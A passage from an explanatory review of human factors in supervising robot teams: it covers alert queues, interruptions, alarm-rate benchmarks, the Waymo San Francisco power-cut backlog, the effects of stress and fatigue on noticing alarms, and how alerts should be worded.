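Lewis and colleagues had two explanations for the disappointing results. People may switch tasks less efficiently when they can't choose the next task themselves. Or the computer may have sent them to robots far from the last one, so they had to reorient themselves each time.

*Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* tested the second explanation by measuring the distance between each robot a participant selected and the next. If distance were the problem, participants who chose for themselves from the full list should have made shorter jumps. In the first experiment, jumps averaged 23.1 units with the full list and 22.7 with one alarm at a time. In the second, they averaged 42.6 with the full list, 43.0 with the quickest repair first and 45.4 in order of arrival. None of these differences was statistically significant.

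Distance therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, and Lewis and colleagues describe the cause as unsolved. Their test could have missed a small effect because they had to include every switch between robots, even those made to look for victims. Straight-line distance is also a crude measure of how hard it is to get oriented, since two robots on opposite sides of a wall can be close together but have completely different views.

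A third possibility is that the guidance suited repairing robots better than finding victims, which participants in the second experiment had been told was their main job. Taking the quickest repair first is the best way to clear a queue of repairs, but the computer's order didn't account for what the participant or the robots were doing in the search. A participant with the full list could leave a stuck robot alone while marking a victim, or choose to fix a robot that was about to enter an unexplored room.

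The single alarm also hid information. A supervisor who sees that robots 3 and 4 are both stuck may realise that they are blocking each other, but one who sees only robot 3 can't. One compromise, which neither experiment included, would be to show all the alerts and highlight one as a suggestion.

### When should a supervisor move on?

A supervisor can also hold up the queue by staying with one robot for too long. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey tested a prompt to move on. They had 24 pairs of people supervise 24 simulated robots and look for victims in three 25-minute sessions.

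In one session, participants got no prompts. In another, when a participant had spent 30 seconds on the same robot, the system used a message and a beep to suggest switching, which the participant could ignore. In the third, the system gave the same prompt and, five seconds later, switched the participant to another robot picked at random.

The prompts had no measurable effect on the number of victims found or missed. But with suggestions, pairs who had divided the robots between them marked victims on the map an average of 88 seconds after the victims appeared, compared with 103 seconds without prompts and 129 with forced switches. Gao and colleagues think forced switches interrupted people's work, and that people then needed time to understand the new robot's surroundings.

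The timing of the prompt may also have contributed. Gao and colleagues chose 30 seconds partly because people in an earlier experiment took about 35 seconds on average to mark a victim after selecting a robot. A forced switch at 35 seconds would have cut off many people who were nearly finished. The next robot was also chosen at random, so the experiment can't show how well people would respond to a forced switch to a robot that urgently needed them.

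### The delay an interruption adds

A supervisor's queue can include tasks besides robots that need attention. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, 2023), 39 people watched videos from four or nine robots and reported any that stopped, drove in circles or turned from side to side. Notifications pulled them away from the videos, in some sessions to answer questions about a possible fault and in others to retype a message to a colleague.

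People with nine robots reported a smaller share of the faults and took longer than people with four. The interruptions had no significant effect on either measure, but they increased workload, and the messages increased it more than the questions about faults did. Participants also found it harder to return to the robots after a message.

Interruptions can delay help in a way that Dahiya and colleagues didn't measure. If a fault began during an interruption, they started timing only when the participant returned to the robots, so the response times reflect how well people resumed monitoring but leave out the time they spent away. For example, if a robot stops five seconds into a 25-second message and the participant reports it six seconds after returning, the recorded response time is six seconds, but the robot has waited 26.

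Participants could also judge each robot from its current behavior, so they had little to remember. Someone halfway through planning a rescue would have more to lose track of. Dahiya and colleagues recommend postponing unrelated tasks while a person is monitoring robots, and perhaps giving monitoring and repairs to different people. In a mine with only one supervisor, postponing tasks is easier than dividing the work, as long as the rescue commander's message can wait.

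### Sharing the queue

With more than one supervisor, the team has to decide who answers which alert. Suppose two people each look after 12 robots, and six of one person's robots raise an alert together. If the supervisors help only their own robots, one has nothing to do while the other's last robot waits 150 seconds. If they share all the robots, they can help two at a time, and the longest wait falls to 60 seconds.

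Half of Gao and colleagues' pairs shared their robots in this way, and the other half divided them. Sharing made no significant difference to the number of victims found, but pairs that shared reported lower workload and talked more, for 178 seconds per session compared with 53. The researchers then built a computer model of the teams, which suggested that sharing balances the work better only when problems fall unevenly between the two people. When both have the same amount to do, sharing mainly adds coordination.

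Coordination failures can make a cluster of tasks harder to handle. In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey studied teams of three people who used nine simulated vehicles to handle 16 tasks, which arrived either steadily or in two bursts. In some teams, each person controlled one type of vehicle, while in others each person had one vehicle of every type and could take on any task.

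The specialised teams finished tasks sooner overall, but the mixed teams coped better with bursts. The printed test statistics for these results don't match their significance levels, so the comparison needs confirming. The mixed teams wasted much of their flexibility because their members often sent vehicles to the same task. In one session, a person had three idle vehicles while another task waited unclaimed.

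A second experiment tested a simple remedy with 24 mixed teams. The map showed claimed tasks as small white symbols, and a list showed the unclaimed ones. With both aids, the average time to complete a task fell from 292 to 242 seconds, and the number of chat messages fell from about 14 to 5 per session. An alert on a shared screen should therefore show whether somebody is already dealing with it, so that two supervisors don't both respond to robot 3 while robot 5 waits.

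### One cause, one alert

The supervisor's queue also gets shorter if the system combines alerts that have the same cause. Suppose a relay failure cuts off six robots. If the supervisor takes 30 seconds to send each one back into radio range, the robots are back in contact after 105 seconds on average and 180 at most. If the system instead sends a single alert, "relay lost, six robots out of contact", and the supervisor restarts the relay in 60 seconds, all six regain contact at the same time.

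Grouping alerts by cause works only if the system identifies the right cause. When a relay failure cuts off six robots, one of them may have overturned just before the relay failed, and a grouped alert would hide that. A safer design lists every affected robot in the grouped alert and removes each one only when it reports again. If five robots return and one doesn't, the system can then raise a separate alert for the missing robot.

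Suppression hides alerts, while prioritising only changes their order. When many alerts arrive at once, the system could hold back those that need no action, such as notice of a completed search, and show them later. Holding back a low-battery warning would be riskier, because the battery continues to drain. Priorities should reflect the time left to act as well as the seriousness of the problem, and the system needs to update them while alerts wait, because an alert that could wait ten minutes when it arrived may be urgent nine minutes later.

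Robots can also reduce the pressure on the supervisor by waiting safely. If a robot stops on firm ground before it reaches mud, an alert that would have been urgent can wait. But stopping is safe only where the robot isn't in anyone's way.

### How many alarms are too many?

Industrial control rooms have had this problem for decades, and two documents give benchmarks for it: EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation. ISA-18.2 puts the most an operator can manage over long periods at about two every ten minutes, and defines an alarm flood as more than ten in ten minutes. For the ten minutes after a major upset, EEMUA 191 treats fewer than ten alarms as manageable and more than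 20 as hard to cope with.

These benchmarks are for plants such as refineries, chemical works and power stations, where trained operators oversee a continuous process and each alarm is supposed to require a response. They are not measured limits for robot supervisors. The army monitoring software that Wilkins and colleagues tested sent a commander one alert every 74 seconds, or about eight in ten minutes, four times the long-term maximum in ISA-18.2. Bahodi and colleagues' game issued warnings at a rate of 120 in ten minutes. Participants could keep up because each warning needed only a few clicks and the sessions were short.

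A supervisor's workload therefore depends on how long each alert takes to handle as well as how many arrive. Ten alerts in ten minutes fill half the period if each takes 30 seconds, but at 90 seconds each they require 15 minutes of work, so the supervisor can't finish them in time even without other duties. The industrial figures are still a useful warning sign, especially the separate benchmark for the period after an upset, because a daily average would hide a burst of alerts in that period.

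### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's large fleet of driverless taxis faced this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. The power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these staff give advice without taking control of the car. Such a request is proactive, but if the answer is slow, the waiting car can become an obstacle.

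Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen even if most crossings go well. Suppose one crossing in 20 led to a request and each request took 30 seconds to answer. The 7,000 crossings would produce 350 requests, or just under three hours of work. Five people on a six-hour evening shift could handle that in about 10% of their time. But if 100 of the requests arrived together, the last car would wait nine and a half minutes before someone got to it.

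The delays also affected emergency services. At least three Waymo cars got in their way, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Its account of a later city hearing describes an ambulance held up for 40 minutes and cars blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. This is a serious weakness, because people trying to report the worst effects of a backlog may have to wait as well.

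Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". The distinction is useful, but the software and the staffing depended on each other. Asking for confirmation is a reasonable precaution when one car is uncertain, but it becomes a problem when one event makes many cars uncertain and the company has too few people to answer them.

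During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reports. The company also announced a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The update is a form of grouping, because one piece of information about the city replaces many separate requests. It also removes some human checks, so its safety depends on how often those checks caught mistakes.

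A Reuters article, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), adds that Waymo had set up its confirmation process during early deployment and was adapting it to the size of its fleet. In the same article, Koopman and Cummings, who co-wrote several of the robot supervision studies described above, argue that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman also warns that an earthquake would have been a problem.

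An earthquake could cut power, block roads and disrupt phone networks at the same time, so an update designed for dark traffic lights would address only some of the problems. Regulators would learn very little from ordinary days' response times about how long cars would wait for help in such an emergency. They could require a company to simulate a large share of its fleet requesting help within the same ten minutes, and to report how long the last car waits.

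## How do stress and fatigue change the response to an alert?

A supervisor under heavy load or stress may miss even a familiar alert, or notice it but have too little time to check whether it is right. After a long quiet spell, supervisors tend to get worse at finding problems that don't trigger an alert. Much of the evidence comes from pilots and laboratory tasks, because experiments with robot teams usually make people busy without making them stressed.

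### Busy, rushed, stressed or tired?

Someone answering a burst of requests at the end of a night shift could be all four at once. But the conditions have different causes, and researchers produce and measure them differently:

| Condition | How researchers produce it | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| **High workload** | More robots, more events or several tasks at once | NASA-TLX, performance on each task, heart rate, brain activity |
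| **Time pressure** | A shorter limit for each decision | Speed, accuracy, ratings of time pressure |
| **Acute stress** (a response to threat) | A simulated emergency, discomfort or being judged | Heart rate, stress hormones, ratings of anxiety |
| **Tiredness from a long watch** | An hour or more of monitoring in which little happens | Missed signals over time, ratings of engagement |

Experiments often mix workload, time pressure and stress. In *Predicting task performance for intelligent human-machine interactions*, Heard, Baskaran and Adams (2022) varied the workload of people supervising a simulated aircraft by giving them one, five or twenty lights and gauges to reset each minute. Twenty a minute leaves three seconds for each, so the busiest condition also added time pressure. Time pressure can in turn cause stress, according to the review *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With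 Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026). Heart rate alone can't distinguish stress from high workload, because it also rises when people work harder.

The robot-team experiments described so far raised workload by adding robots, events or other duties. None was designed to add a threat, so their results may not apply to a supervisor who believes a survivor is about to die.

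### A battery warning that most people missed

*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people notice a warning while absorbed in another task. The 13 participants were French defence staff with experience of operating robots. Each supervised one real ground robot from a closed room. The robot drove itself to a target, and the participant then took over with a joystick to read a short message on each side of the target. During this task, the researchers triggered a low-battery warning, and the robot began driving back to base whenever the participant let go of the joystick.

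The battery icon turned orange above a "Low battery" message, the word "Supervised" flashed twice to show that the robot was driving itself, and the mission stage changed to "Back to base". The researchers had explained these three signs beforehand, and each participant had practised responding to them once. Even so, nine of the 13 kept taking the joystick to drive the robot back to the target. They had 50 seconds to notice the warning, and none of the nine looked at the battery icon.

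| Average after the warning | Nine who missed it | Four who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Heart rate above resting level** | 16.8 beats a minute | 3.2 beats a minute |
| **Share of looking time spent on the robot's video** | 95% | 82% |
| **Areas of the screen looked at** | 3.1 | 7.8 |

Researchers call this attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one source of information and neglects the others. The heart rates suggest that stress caused the tunnelling, but the tunnelling could also have caused the stress, since a person who can't see why a robot keeps driving off might become agitated. The four people who noticed the warning already had lower heart rates and looked around more before it appeared. This is consistent with stress coming first, but four people are too few to be sure.

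In a related experiment, *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) made the warning much harder to miss. The robot's video disappeared for one second, an explanation of the robot's behaviour appeared for three, and then the video returned with the explanation on top for another three. All 11 people who received this message noticed the battery problem, and 10 let the robot return. In a comparison group without the message, 8 of 12 missed the warning and kept working on the target. Chance would produce such a large difference in decisions less than one time in 100.

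The message interrupted the task, put an explanation where people were already looking, and stopped the robot long enough for them to read it, so the experiment can't show which of these helped most. Blanking the video would also be risky if the supervisor were steering another robot past a survivor. The comparison group so closely resembles the 2012 participants in age, education and results that the two papers may include some of the same people, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence that most people miss the warning.

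### Alarms that pilots don't hear

People can miss even an audible alarm, which reaches them wherever they are looking. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, 28 pilots each made two landings in a flight simulator, and an alarm sounded during both. One landing included windshear, a sudden change in wind that can make an aircraft lose height. All 28 pilots noticed the alarm in the landing without windshear, but 11 (39%) failed to report it or react properly in the landing with windshear. Windshear probably raises workload, time pressure and stress together, so any of the three could be responsible.

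Familiarity seems to have helped, since only three of those 11 pilots had already heard the alarm in the easier landing. The other eight first encountered it in windshear. But the robot operators had practised with their battery warning and most still missed it, so one rehearsal isn't always enough.

Inattentional deafness means missing an audible sound because attention is elsewhere. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, 13 pilots in a moving simulator missed 58% of the alarms in a difficult scenario. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* (Callan, Gateau and colleagues, 2018) tested another 13 pilots in a real aeroplane while an instructor staged engine failures and awkward landings. The pilots had to press a button when they heard one of two short chirps. They caught 62% on average, and individual scores ranged from 35% to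 84%.

The figure from the real flights probably overstates how often pilots would miss a genuine alarm. A chirp of one kind or the other sounded every few seconds for about an hour and had no bearing on the flight, so the pilots could sensibly put flying first. Callan and colleagues also excluded five other volunteers, for reasons that included missing too few alarms to analyse.

Both studies recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). About a tenth of a second after an alarm, the brain's response was weaker when the pilot missed the alarm than when the pilot heard it. This suggests that pilots may often have been unaware of the alarms they missed, rather than hearing them and deciding to ignore them. When a log shows unanswered alerts, the supervisor may therefore never have noticed them, which is a fourth possible explanation besides learned discount,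 habituation and lack of time. More accurate alerts would not help a supervisor who can't take them in.

### Working out what the alert means

There is less evidence about how well stressed people interpret an alert once they have noticed it. The nine people who missed the battery warning said that the robot's behaviour had surprised them, yet they kept correcting it instead of looking for a reason. They hadn't seen the information that would have explained it, so we can't infer much from their reaction about how they would have interpreted the warning. Researchers could test interpretation separately by making sure that every participant notices the alert and then asking what it means.

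Citing wider research, Neerincx and colleagues report that stress can impair memory, narrow attention and make people stick to their first choice. In the mine, a supervisor who has just freed two robots from mud might assume that robot 3 has the same problem and not ask why robot 4 has gone quiet as well. This inference from general research on decisions is reasonable, but the review doesn't report an experiment that tested it with people supervising robots.

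### Less time to check the advice

Time pressure is easier to study, because researchers only have to change a time limit. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose which uncrewed vehicle to send on each mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Advice that showed more of how the automation worked made their decisions more accurate, but it didn't reduce the harm done by time pressure.

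*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) tested whether people also check less when they are rushed. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, with either five or ten seconds for each bag. They could see only about 6% of the image at a time, through a window they moved with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much they searched. For half the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether there was a threat.

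Participants who had five seconds to answer were worse at detecting threats. When a bag was safe, they also searched less of the image before deciding. This result covers bags with and without the aid, so it doesn't show that rushed people depend more on advice. Participants knew that failing to answer in time counted as "no threat", so they may have missed some weapons because they hadn't finished searching.

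Other experiments do find that people depend more on automation under time pressure. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports this effect. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, people matching missiles to missions used the automation more often under time pressure, although their approach to the problem didn't change significantly. Rieger and colleagues cite several experiments in which people under extreme time pressure followed an aid more closely. In a simulated drone task, following the aid more closely improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

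Depending more on advice when time is short can be sensible. Suppose a supervisor working alone makes the right choice 85% of the time with 25 seconds and 65% of the time with 12. If an aid is right 80% of the time, a supervisor with 12 seconds who can't check its advice should follow it. If the aid is right only 55% of the time, following it would be automation bias, and the supervisor should trust their own judgement even when rushed. The supervisor needs to know in advance how accurate the aid is, because 12 seconds is too short to find out.

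The effect of time pressure may also depend on whether people see an aid's advice before or after making their own assessment. In further luggage experiments, time pressure didn't harm people who inspected the bag first, although people and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. This order would be hard to arrange in a robot team, because an alert is meant to point out a robot that the supervisor isn't looking at, so it normally has to come before the supervisor's own assessment.

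### Carrying out the response

Once people notice an alarm, they can often respond quickly even under load. In a study by Callan and colleagues, pilots pressed a button an average of 0.8 seconds after the alarms they heard. But pressing a button is much simpler than rerouting a robot, and the pilots didn't have to decide whether to press it.

A slow or missing action can also be deliberate. In the 2011 battery experiment, one participant saw and understood the warning but continued reading the target for 50 seconds because they believed enough power remained.

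The evidence for each step comes from different people doing different jobs:

| Step | Measured with operators of robots or drones | Inferred from other work |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticing** | Missed visual warnings about one real robot | Missed audible alarms in aircraft and simulators |
| **Understanding** | Participants' accounts after the battery experiments | General research on stress, memory and attention |
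| **Choosing** | Less accurate use of advice with 12 seconds than with 25, in a simulation | Luggage screening, face matching and missile planning |
| **Acting** | Repeated use of the joystick after the battery warning | Pilots' button presses and drivers' responses to collision alarms |

Of the studies with robots or drones in this table, only the battery experiments reported a physical sign of stress, and they involved a single robot. The choosing step was measured under time pressure but without a deliberate threat. Combining the findings on each step to describe how a stressed supervisor of four robots would respond therefore requires some guesswork.

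### A long, quiet watch

On many shifts, almost nothing happens for hours. People watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement. Much of it can occur within the first 45 minutes.

One explanation is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource. *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues, 2018) draws on this theory, which suggests that demanding monitoring should be especially tiring. Another explanation is that people with little to do get bored and start thinking about something else. So a tired supervisor needs a break, while a bored one might do better with more work.

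In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, 131 people supervised several simulated drones for two hours with an automated decision aid. Their performance and reported engagement both fell over the mission. The paper describes this as passive fatigue, meaning tiredness from monitoring rather than from hard work. The study can't fully separate boredom from exhaustion, because both can make people lose interest.

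Alerts should help on a quiet watch, because responding to an alert takes less sustained attention than searching for problems. But they don't help with problems that the system misses. Suppose a system misses 20% of problems and a fresh supervisor finds 80% of those, so 4% of all problems go undetected. If the supervisor finds only 60% after an hour, that figure doubles to 8%, even though the alert system works as well as before. A tired supervisor may also take longer to respond to an alert that ends a quiet period.

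Testing that last possibility requires a different experiment from the usual ones. On the second day of Heard and colleagues' study, workload sometimes jumped straight from its lowest level to its highest, but the quiet periods lasted only five minutes. A more realistic test would have people watch robots working normally for two hours and then send them six alerts at once.

### Do proactive alerts help most under stress?

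Proactive alerts seem well suited to a stressed supervisor because they provide more time and a forecast that the supervisor would otherwise have to make. Neerincx and colleagues recommend forecasts partly so that teams can prepare before the pressure peaks.

In the lead-time budget for robot 3, a calm supervisor needed 45 seconds to respond, including 21 to understand the problem and enter an order, and the robot needed another 60. If stress doubles those 21 seconds, the total rises from 105 seconds to 126. An alert 105 seconds ahead would then come too late to save the robot, although it would be early enough for a calm supervisor. An alert 145 seconds ahead would give either supervisor enough time.

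This calculation assumes that the supervisor notices the alert. The battery warning in Dehais and colleagues' experiments was proactive, since it came before the loss of power, but most people without the special message missed it. More lead time helps only if the supervisor's attention widens again before the time runs out, or if something else draws their attention to the alert. Repeating the alert might not be enough, because a supervisor concentrating on one robot's video may miss the second warning for the same reason as the first.

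Forecasts also have to be judged, and this is the step that time pressure makes less accurate. Take the drifting robot again, with a four-minute detour that avoids a 20-minute delay. A calm supervisor might look at the camera and reject the needless warnings, while a rushed one might order a detour every time. Three minutes ahead, only 15% of warnings are correct. Each correct warning gains 16 minutes and each needless one costs four, so obeying all of them gives

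0.15 × 16 − 0.85 × 4 = −1.0 minute per warning

At 105 seconds, 33% of warnings are correct, and the same habit gains about 2.6 minutes per warning. So a supervisor too rushed to check forecasts may be better off with later ones that are more often right. The lead-time budget, by contrast, favours earlier warnings for people who respond slowly.

Early warnings might add to the stress. Neerincx and colleagues note that stress responses can begin before a deadline, when people anticipate the demands. A supervisor who receives five forecasts of trouble may feel under pressure while all the robots are still working. If stress also makes people more likely to stick with their first choice, the supervisor may continue with a detour after the affected robot has recovered.

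The claim is therefore most convincing for failures that are nearly certain and have a simple response, such as calling back a robot with a low battery, and much weaker for uncertain forecasts that require checking. None of the experiments described here compared early and late alerts both with and without stress, so they can't show whether the benefit is greater for stressed supervisors.

Such an experiment would have to be large because it would compare the benefit of early alerts for stressed supervisors with the benefit for calm ones. If early alerts prevented ten more failures in every hundred for calm and stressed supervisors alike, they would be useful under stress, but no more useful than usual. To detect a medium-sized difference between the two benefits, researchers would need about 128 people in each of four groups, twice the group size needed to compare two conditions.

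### Can alerts adapt to the supervisor's state?

If a system could tell that a supervisor was overloaded, it could change how or when it sent an alert. Heard and colleagues give the example of a person who is already speaking. A spoken alert would compete with the conversation, so the system could delay it or show it on the screen. Their software estimates workload every five seconds from heart rate and other bodily signals, with separate figures for thinking, physical effort, seeing, hearing and speaking. It also uses these estimates to predict the person's performance up to five minutes ahead, which might allow the system to reduce the load before mistakes begin.

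Heard and colleagues report accurate predictions from a version tuned to each person. However, workload on the second day of their experiment changed every five minutes, so a prediction exactly five minutes ahead always fell in a different condition from the current one. The software could have learned from this fixed schedule that a busy period was about to end, but a real mission has no such schedule. The participants also supervised only one simulated aircraft, so the results may not hold for a robot team.

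Bodily signals can also be slow. Heard and colleagues made each condition last five minutes because signals such as heart rate may take that long to reflect a change in workload. But six robots can raise an alert within a second, and the lead-time budget for robot 3 was less than two minutes. The number of unanswered alerts would probably indicate sudden overload faster than heart rate.

EEG can respond within a fraction of a second, but it is hard to interpret. In the simulator study in which pilots missed 58% of alarms, software distinguished missed alarms from heard ones with 72% accuracy. Suppose it is equally good at recognising both kinds, and a supervisor misses ten of every 100 alarms. The software would flag about seven of the ten missed alarms, but also about 25 of the 90 heard ones. If the system repeated every flagged alarm, only about 22% of the repeats would be needed.

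*The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* explains that, outside the laboratory, the brain's response to a single alarm is difficult to separate from its other activity. After Callan and colleagues removed poor signals from their in-flight recordings, an average of only 26 of the 64 electrodes remained usable.

The harm from a wrong estimate of the supervisor's state depends on how the system uses it. Repeating an alert that the supervisor already heard wastes a few seconds, unless it happens so often that people stop listening. Delaying an urgent alert because the system wrongly judges the supervisor to be overloaded could lead to the loss of a robot. With today's accuracy, using these estimates to add a second signal or postpone routine messages would be safer than using them to hold back urgent warnings.

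A simpler method is for the system to ask the supervisor to acknowledge each urgent alert, and to repeat the alert if no answer comes. This requires no electrodes and avoids collecting medical data about people at work, which Neerincx and colleagues warn may conflict with workers' privacy. But an acknowledgment can't show whether the supervisor understood the alert, and a rushed person may press the button just to stop the noise.

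## What should an alert say, and how should it be delivered?

An alert's wording and its form (text, sound or vibration) affect whether a supervisor understands it in time. A good alert gives the supervisor enough information to choose a response and is short enough to leave time to carry it out.

### Building an alert piece by piece

Suppose drone 3 is searching a hillside and will pass behind a ridge in 40 seconds. The ridge will probably block its radio link, and without the link the supervisor can't see its camera images or send it new orders. A complete alert might read: "Drone 3: link loss predicted in 40 seconds, 70% likely. Ridge ahead blocks radio. Climb 30 metres or turn back."

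The table splits this alert into six pieces. The reading times assume four words a second.

| Piece | Wording | What the supervisor can do with it | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which robot** | Drone 3 | Find it on the map | 0.5 s |
| **What is predicted** | Link loss predicted | Judge how serious the problem is | 0.75 s |
| **By when** | In 40 seconds | Decide whether to finish the current task first | 0.75 s |
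| **How likely** | 70% likely | Weigh acting against leaving the drone alone | 0.5 s |
| **Why** | Ridge ahead blocks radio | Check the prediction and rule out unsuitable responses | 1 s |
| **What can be done** | Climb 30 metres or turn back | Choose a response | 1.5 s |

The time needs the most careful wording. "In 40 seconds" is out of date by the time the supervisor reads it, so the screen should count down. The phrase could also mean either the time until the problem occurs or the time left to act. If the link will drop in 40 seconds and the drone needs 10 seconds to climb, the supervisor has only 30 seconds to act. "Act within 30 seconds" makes the deadline clear.

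Users of such systems often ask what a figure includes. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger et al., 2024) tested software that helps airline pilots choose another airport when they can't reach their destination. Of the 32 pilots, 17 wanted to know exactly what the software took into account, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach. Far fewer asked how the software weighted its criteria or why it had recommended a particular airport.

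An alert should state the cause of the predicted problem so that the supervisor can check the forecast against the map. The cause also affects how the supervisor should respond, since climbing would help if a ridge were blocking the signal but not if the transmitter were failing. In the experiment with the screw-sorting robot, people diagnosed problems better when the messages included the cause, although those messages also came earlier.

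Reading one alert takes five of the 40 seconds before the link drops. If six drones are heading behind the ridge together, reading all six alerts takes 30 seconds, which leaves too little time to act on any of them. Spoken at 150 words a minute, each alert would last eight seconds, so the sixth would begin just as the links dropped. If each alert contained only the first three pieces, the supervisor could read all six in 12 seconds and open the details of one.

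### How much explanation is too much?

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied how much explanation people can take in while watching several drones search for someone in an emergency. Their software explains why a drone has changed its behaviour, for example that it is flying lower and slower because it has detected mist. In an early version, a large box showed the drone's actions, the reason for them and the changes in speed and altitude. When 26 students reviewed recordings of missions, 83% couldn't understand or check all the events that happened at once.

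The researchers then put two short phrases beside the drone's icon on the map, one for the event and one for the drone's response. The large box appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low.

They tested the new design with five recordings of about 90 seconds each. Seventy-eight people recruited online watched one recording each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. Two of the recordings showed one drone reacting to mist while another reacted to a person. Among the online participants, 64% of those who saw the brief explanations understood both events, compared with 48% of those who saw the detailed ones.

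This difference could be due to chance. Even if all 78 people had been split evenly between these two recordings, a 16-point gap would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The result still fits what participants reported. They most often complained that things happened too fast, and some lost track while moving between the map and the information panel.

A brief explanation can still mislead supervisors if it is wrong. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experienced participants accepted that a person was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. But every recording included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more sceptical without one.

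The online participants' responses suggest that an alert should make its evidence easy to check. More than 80% looked at the drone's video, or wanted to, when a single event occurred, but only about 20% reported looking at both videos when two events occurred together. Placing a camera image beside the message would save the supervisor from searching for it. The rule of showing details only when confidence is low would hide them when a drone is confident but wrong.

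### Reporting a status or recommending an action

An alert can report a status, such as "ridge ahead blocks radio", or recommend an action, such as "climb 30 metres". A recommendation can save time, which matters when only 30 seconds are left, but a supervisor who follows it without checking may not notice that the system has misidentified the cause or that there is a power line above the drone.

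*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared status and command displays in a flight simulator study of 27 pilots. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, and the two require largely opposite responses. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The aids were right 70% of the time.

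Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report how often the pilots stalled, meaning that the aircraft lost lift. The rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with correct information and 89% with wrong information. If those rates applied evenly across the approaches, an aid that was right 70% of the time would give

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39%

The pilots would therefore have stalled more often with the aids than without them. On the same assumption, an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to stall no more often than they would without it. The real threshold could be higher, because pilots might check a more reliable aid less and do worse when it failed.

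Those rates combine the status and command displays. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the type of icing was unfamiliar. They conclude that a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, draw on the same experiment to suggest commands for urgent problems, such as a stall, where an immediate response is worth the risk of a wrong one. They prefer a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have severe consequences.

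By that reasoning, an alert could recommend that drone 3 turn back, because turning back needlessly wastes only a minute or two. A recommendation to land immediately would need much stronger evidence, since landing on a wooded hillside could destroy the drone.

### Can people check a recommendation quickly?

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with airline pilots compared recommendations with hints, which are less directive. One group of eight pilots got airport recommendations once an emergency began. Another got continuous hints, even during normal flight, that highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. A third group got hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency, and a fourth got neither.

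In one scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg airport and the software recommended Hanover without accounting for the many other flights that would divert there. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI help. Four pilots with hints and three with both did the same. Only the difference between recommendations and no help was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that hints are safer than recommendations.

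Pilots decided no faster with recommendations than with hints in any of the three scenarios, apparently because they had to check the recommended airport before accepting it. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots who had both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner on average than pilots with recommendations alone, though this difference could, just barely, be due to chance. Many of them had already planned where to go in an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

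A robot supervisor could prepare in the same way if the map always showed where the radio signal was weak. They would already know about the ridge when the alert arrived, and could quickly judge the instruction to "climb 30 metres".

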